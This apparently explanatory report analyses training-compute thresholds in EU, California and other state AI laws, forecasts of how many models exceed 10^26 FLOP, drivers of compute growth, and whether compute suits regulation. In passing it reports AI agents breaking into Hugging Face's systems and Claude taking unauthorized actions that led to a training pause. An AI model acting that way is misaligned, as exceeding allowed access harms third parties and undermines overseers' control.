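California's rule clearly includes reinforcement learning, so the total is at least 9×10^25. The rule doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that generating text comes before training and isn't part of it. California could reply that the developer generated the text only to train this model, so the computing power was "used" for training. The developer's reading is closer to the wording, but neither is certain without an official interpretation.

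Whether synthetic data counts matters most if this is the developer's largest model. If it counts, the developer becomes a frontier developer and may have to publish a framework as well as a transparency report. If the developer has already trained a larger model, it is a frontier developer either way, and this affects only whether the new model needs its own report and the other protections for frontier models.

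Even without the synthetic data, another 1×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the model's total to 10^26, and any further training would make it a frontier model. In the EU, the developer has to count the synthetic data, but the model is far above the 10^25 threshold without it. For a model a tenth of the size, counting the synthetic data would raise the total from 9×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 and put it over the EU threshold.

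### What Anthropic's statement means for the state laws

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Its count is close to California's, which also includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. If Anthropic's count leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data and regulators decide to include it, some of the models could still be above the threshold.

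Unless that happens, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under the state laws, so Anthropic has no legal duty to publish transparency reports for them. It can publish similar information voluntarily.

Anthropic has the duties of a frontier developer if it has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, and Vladimir Nesov suspects that Mythos or Fable is above that threshold. In that case, Anthropic would almost certainly also have the duties of a large developer, including the audits in Illinois. Those duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure.

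A competitor with equally good algorithms and no run above 10^26 FLOP would have neither set of duties in the three states, however capable its models were. In the EU, the presumption would still apply to any of its models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and to the Claude models between the two thresholds. It would not apply to any Claude models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would have to rely on their capabilities or impact instead.

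IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. The recommended threshold is the same as the EU's, but Anthropic's proposal would exempt smaller companies, unlike the EU's rule.

McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone meant that regulation didn't cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. His claim is plausible if the models involved were below the threshold. Cooley describes catastrophic risk under the California and New York laws in terms of incidents involving a frontier model, so these provisions don't cover a serious incident involving a smaller model, even at a large frontier developer.

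## How many models will pass the thresholds?

In spring 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and two researchers from the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI forecast 24. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's list and its later estimate for Grok 4 included only three models above that level, one of them based on a speculative estimate. Missing information explains part of the gap, but there may also be fewer such models than forecast.

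### From the largest run to a count

Epoch AI first projects the largest training run of each year with the hardware method, using the cost of the cluster, its computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. At the start of 2025, the largest cluster cost about $3 billion. The middle of Epoch AI's price range for an H100, including servers and networking, is $36,000, so $3 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. Running for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 2.8×10^26 FLOP, about 60% of the estimate for Grok-3.

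Epoch AI then extends the trends. Investment has grown about threefold a year, speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, and in the median projection training runs initially get 13% longer each year. Together, these multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6-fold trend that the median scenario is meant to continue.

Epoch AI then estimates how much compute other models use relative to the largest one. It measured how far each notable model from 2010 to 2024 was above or below the compute trend of its time, then rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1. This gives a distribution with a few models near the top and many much smaller ones. It adjusts the top of the distribution to match a separate projection of how many models will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

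Finally, Epoch AI projects how many notable models developers will publish that year and draws that many values from the distribution, each representing a separate training run. If the largest run is 10^28 FLOP, a draw of 3% represents a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, which counts toward the total above 10^26, while a draw of 0.5% represents 5×10^25 FLOP and doesn't count.

### What the three scenarios assume

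| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025, but progress disappoints and investment stalls. Only one or two developers keep training at the largest scale. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers stay close to the leader.

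Epoch AI lowered the 2030 investment figures from about $300 billion in the median scenario and about $2 trillion in the aggressive one after checking how much electricity the projected training would need. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, roughly the highest forecast Epoch AI found for all AI use worldwide. Epoch AI called this plausible but unlikely. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts, half of what Epoch AI expected to be available for AI.

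If investment started at $3 billion and tripled every year, it would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028. Under the lower median figure, investment reaches that level only in 2030, so the median scenario is a little more cautious than a simple extrapolation of the trend it is supposed to continue.

Which assumption matters most depends on the year. In 2025, 10^26 FLOP was near the frontier, so the count depended heavily on how many developers could train models close in scale to the largest. By 2030, a model of that size would be about average in the median scenario, so the total number of notable models and how training compute is distributed among them matter more. That distribution has varied a good deal, and using the one from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two. Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs matter least.

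Epoch AI tested the approach by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These results are fairly good for a period that included the rise of large language models. However, Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly in this test, so the results don't show whether it could have predicted investment, where the scenarios differ most.

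### A forecast that starts from total compute

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute available for AI and then divides it among models.

Kumar and Manning combined two estimates of how fast that total was growing. Compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast based on chip production and data-center construction put growth for all AI work at 3.4-fold a year. They gave the second estimate three times as much weight, which yields growth of 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

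To divide the training compute, they used a pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest run, the share of training compute spent on models of that size or smaller is roughly

A(m) = m^k

where k is close to 1. With k = 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run together use 10% of the compute, and models above a tenth use the other 90%. The simulation draws models from each size range until it has used up the compute for that range. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different growth rates, values of k and sizes for the largest run.

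The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

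The weighting of the two growth rates was a judgement call. Giving the faster rate a tenth of the weight lowers the median 2028 count of models above 10^26 FLOP from 81 to 64, while equal weights raise it to 101.

Kumar and Manning checked the simulation against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had set the simulation's parameters using data from the same years and some intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54. The result for 2024 is stronger evidence, because they had left that year out when fitting the pattern. The simulation gave a median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set that year's largest run to match GPT-4o.

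The two forecasts agree closely for the start of 2027 but differ for the start of 2028, when Epoch AI's median is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP and Kumar and Manning's is 47. The agreement for 2027 isn't strong evidence that the forecasts are right, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models and share its gaps, especially among models far below the frontier.

Neither forecast gives the number of models that a law would cover. Kumar and Manning point out that their totals include models offered only in China, which the EU's rules wouldn't cover, but leave out other companies' modifications of existing models, which the rules might cover.

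### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold falls further down the range of model sizes each year. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run so far, rises with the frontier.

Suppose developers train 30 models in each period, ten in each of the three powers of ten below the largest run, and the largest run grows tenfold from one period to the next. If compute grows fivefold a year, each period lasts about 17 months.

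| Period | Largest run | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 FLOP | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10^28 FLOP | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 10^29 FLOP | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 10^30 FLOP | 30 | 90 | 10 |

The number of new models above the fixed threshold rises even though developers train the same number of models in every period. Once every new model is above the threshold, the count can grow only if developers train more models. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^25 FLOP are still rising, from 22 new models in 2025 to 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

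A short calculation shows why their relative count stays level. Let T be all the compute spent on training in a year and L the share used by the largest run. About 0.9T goes to models within a factor of ten of that run, and a typical model in this range (the geometric mean of its two ends) uses L × T ÷ √10. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

number of models near the frontier ≈ 2.8 ÷ L

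T cancels out, so more compute makes these models larger but not more numerous. Their number depends on how concentrated training is. Only five or six models can be near the frontier if the largest run uses half of all training compute, compared with about 56 if it uses 5%. Kumar and Manning kept the same range for L, the largest run's share, from 5% to 50% in every year from 2025 to 2028, so the flat trend largely follows from that assumption. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, where many developers keep up with the leader, the number near the frontier rises to 56 by 2030.

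Past counts were also less steady than the forecast medians. In Kumar and Manning's data, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. One unusually large run can change the number sharply. Before Grok-3, the highest figure on Epoch AI's list was 5.0×10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A threshold at a tenth of that would have been 5×10^24, which all 25 models with a figure exceed. Grok-3 would have raised the threshold to 4.6×10^25, which only six of the 25 exceed. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the reference run at the start of each three-month period, which would give developers some notice.

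### How do the forecasts compare with 2026?

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP has held up so far, although the evidence is thin. Epoch AI had counted 33 models by mid-2025, already above the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. If developers had kept announcing two a month, as in 2024, the total would have been about 67 by late November 2026, within the forecast range of 51 to 119, but nobody has published a count that would confirm this.

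Outsiders mostly have only suspicions about which models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The table counts the models that are above this threshold, or could be, according to earlier estimates and arguments.

| Evidence | Models | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI estimate well above 10^26 | Grok-3, Grok 4 | 2 |
| Disputed estimate or outside guess | GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Mythos and Fable (counted as one), Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 | 7 |
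| No estimate, but the developer has enough chips | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra, a Grok model trained on Colossus 2 | 11 |

Even if every guess is right, the total is 11, which matches Epoch AI's conservative scenario and is just below Kumar and Manning's interval. Epoch AI's median would require almost 20 more runs that nobody has identified. The true total could still be higher than 11, because hardly anyone outside the companies has tried to estimate the compute used to train most of the models released in 2026.

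The shortfall may have begun in 2025. Epoch AI's median projection was ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but the table lists only five candidates released by then: both Grok models, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, though it might have been expected to use more.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP, with a range of zero to five. The median would be about right if Mythos and GPT-5.5 are as large as some outsiders think, and a count of zero would still fall within the range. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models, reported by EconoTimes, would also fit the forecast.

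### Were the forecasts too high?

The aggressive scenario was almost certainly too high. Reaching 80 models by January 2027 would have taken about three and a half new runs above 10^26 FLOP a month since Grok-3. In 2024, developers announced only about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP, reported by IT之家, also suggests the scenario was too high.

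The median forecasts were probably too high as well. Both assume that developers will turn a growing supply of chips into larger training runs much as they did before. Kumar and Manning assumed that final training runs would take a constant share of computing power through 2026. The supply did grow roughly as they expected, since OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold in 2025, but the share going to final runs seems to have fallen. OpenAI planned to spend more on research compute that year, yet GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

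Better algorithms can also keep a strong model below the threshold. In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that methods available since 2026 make training about three times as compute-efficient. If so, a developer could match a model trained with older methods on 3×10^26 FLOP using only 10^26. He also cut his estimate for Anthropic's next large model from 6×10^27 FLOP to 1.5×10^27. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its projection because it could either raise or lower investment.

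Nesov also guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining the same model and release several versions along the way. If so, a series of new Claude or GPT models could come from a single training run, and Epoch AI's projection would count them as one. The number of releases in 2026 would then be a poor guide to whether the projection was right.

The recent pauses probably explain little of the shortfall. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, but a typical 100-day run started in November wouldn't have finished until 2027 anyway. OpenAI's pause in September could have pushed a release into 2027, but such a delay would account for one or two models, far fewer than 20.

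The medians may not be too high, because so few runs are publicly visible. Google and OpenAI have published no compute figures for their recent models, and some large models have not been released. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心, and OpenAI's include one from November. Both forecasts exclude such models until the public knows about them, so a count made in mid-2027 could differ considerably from one made now.

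Hardware doesn't rule out the median forecasts either. Thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP spread over two years would occupy about 120,000 H100s, around 2% of the chips that the five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The companies could easily have trained that many models, but they may not have wanted to.

The true number is more likely to be between 10 and 20 than near 30, but this judgement is based on a few disputed estimates. The European Commission may be able to count more accurately, because the notifications it receives under the 10^25 threshold would show how many of the models offered in the EU are also above 10^26.

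## What do compute records say about future models?

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run three years from now will be 125 times the size of today's. Forecasters who extend the record this way need to know what has driven the growth, because some of the causes may not last much longer. They also have to estimate what a model trained with the extra compute could do, which is much harder.

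### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The first transformer was trained on 8 chips for 12 hours, and Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips for about two months, according to an Epoch AI text copied on Longterm Wiki. That is about 2,000 times as many chips for about 120 times as long, so training compute would have grown about 240,000-fold even if chips had not become faster.

Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in frontier training compute to using more chips and about a third to longer runs, which leaves a little over a quarter for faster chips. These shares are on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply one another can be added. Applying them to fivefold growth gives the rates in the last column.

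| Source of growth | Share | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 40% | 1.9-fold |
| Longer runs | about 33% | 1.7-fold |
| Faster chips | about 27% | 1.5-fold |

The split depends on the models and years in the sample. The share of growth attributed to more chips rose to 48% when Epoch AI counted only the five largest models of each period instead of the ten largest. Epoch AI left out utilization, which seemed to improve 1.1-fold a year, because it had figures for only 22 models. The share attributed to longer runs is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it at a third for the period since 2018, but it measured growth in run length of 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which would explain only a fifth of fivefold annual growth in compute.

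The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of endpoints. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google network trained on 800 chips in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 chips in 2024. That is growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Google used even more chips for Gemini Ultra but did not publish the details.

According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, with better hardware playing a smaller part. But spending cannot remove the limits on moving data. As a developer adds chips to a run of fixed length, more data has to move within and between the chips every second, and at some point the chips spend too much time waiting for it.

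### Why very long runs stop paying off

A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline can start training now or wait for better chips. Waiting buys more computing speed per dollar but leaves less time to use it. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* works out the best compromise. If speed per dollar grows exponentially at a rate g, and the developer buys chips at time S and trains until the deadline T, then

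compute ∝ e^(gS) × (T − S)

The total is largest when the run lasts T − S = 1/g. *The Longest Training Run* used a hardware growth rate of 0.281 a year, which gives 3.55 years. No frontier developer trains for nearly that long, so hardware progress alone hardly limits the length of their runs.

Better algorithms shorten the limit on run length considerably, because a developer who starts later can also use newer methods. Epoch AI has since updated the calculation, assuming that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The combined rate is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4 a year, and its inverse gives a limit of about 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, but it could happen anytime from August 2025 to September 2029.

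On these assumptions, a training run can exceed the limit by a few months with little waste, but a two-year run wastes much of the budget. If the deadline is 12 months away, a developer who waits 3.4 months and then trains for 8.6 gets only about 6% more out of the budget than one who starts immediately. If the deadline is two years away, a developer who waits and trains for only the last 8.6 months gets more than twice as much as one who starts immediately.

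The calculation also assumes that developers can't change their chips or methods once a run starts. Epoch AI thinks they can add new chips partway through, so it left growing budgets out of its main estimate. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* explains that growing budgets would have been another reason to start later. That critique found that past runs were within all but the shortest of Epoch AI's original limits, but the data did not support Epoch AI's account of how researchers choose the length of a run. This doesn't refute the limit, because most past runs were far shorter than 8.6 months. They would have been within the limit whatever their developers were thinking, so they can't show what will happen when runs get close to it.

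If runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Dividing fivefold annual growth by the measured 1.4-fold annual increase in run length leaves 3.6-fold growth a year. If longer runs instead account for a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, 2.9-fold growth remains. After three years, the largest run would be 25 to 45 times its present size instead of 125 times.

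To make up the difference, developers would have to increase their chip counts about 2.7- to 3.2-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. The chips don't all need to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

### What the largest data center could train

Data centers are easier to observe than training runs, and their capacity limits what a company can train. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

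At 40% of their 16-bit peak, that many H100s would perform 4.6×10^20 operations per second, or 4.0×10^27 operations in 100 days. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4. Because the 7% figure is rounded, the result could be anywhere from 3.7×10^27 to 4.3×10^27.

| Run using all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilization | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 4.0×10^27 FLOP | 8.0×10^27 FLOP |
| 8.6 months | 1.0×10^28 FLOP | 2.1×10^28 FLOP |

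The figures in the 8-bit column are optimistic, since DeepSeek's chips seem to have reached only about 17% of their 8-bit peak during V3's training. All the figures in the table are upper limits in practice, because a training run would have to share the site with other work.

Growth in training compute is already close to the limit of what a single site can supply. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run in July 2027 would use about 1.25×10^28 FLOP, three times what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days of 16-bit training. A developer would have to use an entire site of that size for most of a year, train in 8-bit, or combine several sites.

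Larger sites are likely, but it is hard to predict when they will open. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that building and reserving a data center takes one to two years (Fortune, 2026). Companies therefore had to commit by the end of 2026 to most of the sites that will open in 2027 and early 2028. Transformer reported in 2025 that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had opened that year and was already expanding.

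There are enough chips for a site bigger than Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That would fill Colossus 2 almost twice. A larger site in 2027 or 2028 looks plausible, though shipment figures aren't enough to tell how many of the chips will end up in one place.

Companies also have a financial reason to build less than the trend suggests. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and Fortune reported Amodei's reasoning that continued growth at that rate could in theory justify spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. But he had to order the computing before he knew the revenue, and if he bought that much and revenue came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. Forecasters who extend the investment trend implicitly assume that executives will keep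 taking such risks.

### From compute to capability

A forecast of compute is of little use for predicting future models without a forecast of algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually express efficiency growth as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Epoch AI uses a factor of three, with an interval from two to six.

The table shows how much difference that interval makes. It gives the compute a developer would need later to match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today.

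| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^26 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0×10^26 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.3×10^26 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | 3.7×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7×10^26 | 2.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^24 | 15 months |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a developer that cannot afford to train a frontier model now could match today's best model in three years with about as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If it falls sixfold a year, the developer would need only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3.

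At the frontier, better algorithms add to what a larger run can achieve. Forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount of compute that a developer using today's methods would need for the same result. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year when efficiency doubles annually and thirtyfold when it improves sixfold. Over three years, those rates compound to 1,000-fold and 27,000-fold growth. If training runs stopped getting longer, that growth would be lower by a factor of only three to five, so uncertainty about algorithms matters much more than uncertainty about run length.

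Researchers disagree about the rate partly because they test different improvements. The researcher Gundlach measured six well-known changes to language-model training. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, criticizes these experiments for omitting many of the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. One of the omitted methods is Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters, which the comment credits with roughly a twofold gain by itself.

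The comment also compares older model families on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible way to finish a passage, and reports a gain of more than tenfold. The objection about missing methods is fair, but the HellaSwag result is weaker evidence for a general rate because a change in training data can help a lot on one test and hardly at all on another.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also affect the limit on how long a training run should last. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best run would last less than six months, because a model would fall behind newer methods while it was still in training.

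### Using compute to forecast timelines

Some forecasters relate compute directly to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* finds the relationship in its title by comparing models with published estimates. On that basis, if compute grew fivefold each year, task length would roughly triple each year, doubling about every seven months. If training runs stopped getting longer, the doubling time would rise to between 9 and 11 months.

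The relationship between compute and task length is too loose for a confident forecast. Compute explains 73% of the variation in task length, and a model's release date predicts task length better than its compute does. Later models also have better algorithms and more post-training, so some of the gain attributed to compute comes from those improvements. A forecaster who took the fivefold gain from this relationship and then added threefold efficiency growth would count part of the progress twice.

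Recent evidence from Anthropic also counts against forecasts based on compute alone. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. METR thought much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Yet Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement are both right, progress sped up without most of the company's models needing record amounts of training compute.

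Training compute may still matter indirectly. A company needs chips to run experiments and AI research agents, and the largest model may supply training data for smaller ones. Forecasters who want to account for these effects would do better to track a company's total computing capacity than the size of its final runs.

### How good were earlier forecasts?

GPT-5 is the best-known case in which projecting from past training compute gave the wrong answer. If OpenAI had continued its 100-fold increases from one GPT model to the next, GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP to train, but Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5×10^25.

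The growth trend in training compute predicted the industry's largest run much better than it predicted OpenAI's next model. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 gives about 10^27 FLOP for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. By then xAI had finished Grok 4 with about 5×10^26 FLOP, so the projection was too high by a factor of two for the largest run anywhere, but by a factor of twenty for GPT-5. OpenAI had found that post-training was a cheaper way to improve its models. The trend in record runs can continue after one company changes strategy, as long as another keeps building larger models.

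Hardware limits also made OpenAI's pattern unlikely to last. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would take a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. Doing so every three years might be feasible, as capacity would need to grow about fivefold each year.

You also predicted in 2025 that nobody would pretrain a model with 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 for Mythos Preview is right, the forecast was about a year too late. If Mythos used no more than 3×10^26, the forecast has been correct so far. It is hard to score without figures from the developers.

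Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. To reach it by the end of 2030, the compute of the largest run would have to grow threefold a year from Grok 4's release, which is within the range of growth rates that might remain if runs stop getting longer. But if Grok 4 was still the largest run at the end of 2026, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year over the remaining four years.

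In 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would occupy 19 data centers the size of Colossus 2 for 8.6 months. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that rate, the run would have to take a growing share of the world's chips, so 2×10^29 looks harder to reach than it did in 2024, though not impossible. The analysis was also about what would be feasible, and a company with the chips for a larger run can decide against it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

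### Have the pauses of 2026 changed the outlook?

Anthropic was due to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026, but Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was postponing it for "at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

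Outsiders can't check either date. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and that the company had already told investors in a 26 October filing about a delay of "more than a month". The post accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Even if the dates are exact, a six-week delay makes little difference to a compute forecast. If compute grows fivefold a year, it changes the expected size of a run by about 20%, far less than the error in most outside estimates. The run doesn't have to be smaller, since Anthropic can keep adding chips while it waits. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time but by no means all.

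Moving researchers to other work could matter more. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had paused some training environments and given its pretraining researchers security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If these moves slow the search for better algorithms, they will affect the most uncertain part of the forecast, and the effect won't appear in any count of FLOP.

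A recurring delay would also slow growth more than a single one. Amodei wants Congress to make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next. If a developer trained one new generation a year and lost the whole waiting period each time, fivefold annual growth would fall to between 3.6-fold and 4-fold. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

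In December, Vladimir Nesov cut his projection for Anthropic's next large model to a quarter of its previous value because of the company's statement about its existing models. The six-week delay alone would have changed the projection by only about a fifth.

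## Is training compute a good trigger for regulation?

Because of better algorithms and more post-training, training compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to, so a compute threshold is a rough way to find dangerous models. People who favor thresholds mostly accept this, but they argue that a regulator has to choose which models to look at before anyone can test them, and that compute is the most useful number available that early. This argument is still fairly good for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it has become much weaker for 10^26, since Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with less than that.

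### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called compute the most suitable metric then available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve closer scrutiny. One reason they gave is that compute can be estimated early. A developer has to reserve chips before a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use months before there is a model to test. At that stage, a regulator can ask about the developer's plans and how it will protect the model's weights from theft. Test results come later, and the number of users isn't known until after release.

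Compute is also easy to calculate, and Heim and Koessler considered small differences between counting methods a minor problem. The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so a 20% error amounted to about seven weeks of growth. That is accurate enough for a regulator who wants to cover roughly the right generation of models, but a company that estimates its run at 9.5×10^24 FLOP can't be sure it is below a threshold of 10^25.

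They argue that evading the threshold is self-defeating. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold also gets a weaker model, which is presumably less dangerous. This argument holds only if the law counts every operation that improves the model. The EU's rules leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, so the hypothetical student model discussed earlier comes to 1.1×10^25 FLOP instead of 5.9×10^25. A developer could therefore shift much of its compute to operations the law doesn't count and lose little capability.

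Compute costs money, so a threshold also tends to spare small developers, though how well depends on where it is set. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10^25 about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford the smaller run, so a threshold of 10^25 doesn't by itself limit the burden to the largest companies.

Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to give regulators a view of the largest models and make companies spend money on understanding the risks, but not to determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They thought a law could require some precautions above the threshold if the company could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. They also thought most AI regulation shouldn't depend on training compute at all.

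A compute threshold used as a first filter is better set too low than too high, because missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model that is caught has to write some reports and run some tests, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that is missed. This favors 10^25 over 10^26 as long as the duties that follow are light, though the case weakens with each duty lawmakers add.

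### Does compute still track risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds could soon be obsolete. One reason is that training algorithms become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train can be matched a year or two later by one trained with less than that.

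Heim and Koessler replied that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. But they conceded that it isn't obvious which way to move the threshold. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it. Regulators would have reason to raise it if the models above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if many small developers start to cross it. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks, so good evidence on efficiency may not be enough to set it.

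Post-training raises a more damaging objection. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because the known scaling laws described pretraining. They also thought post-training used too little compute to matter. It usually took about 1% as much as pretraining, and apart from one small robotics model, they knew of no case above about 14%. Companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time seemed impractical.

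The argument from size is weaker than it was. Cursor says it used several times more compute on the later training of Composer 2.5 than on the base model. The EU and California cover such cases by counting post-training compute, but this doesn't address large gains that take little compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that post-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer who got that gain with 1% more operations would barely raise the total, even if the law counted all of them.

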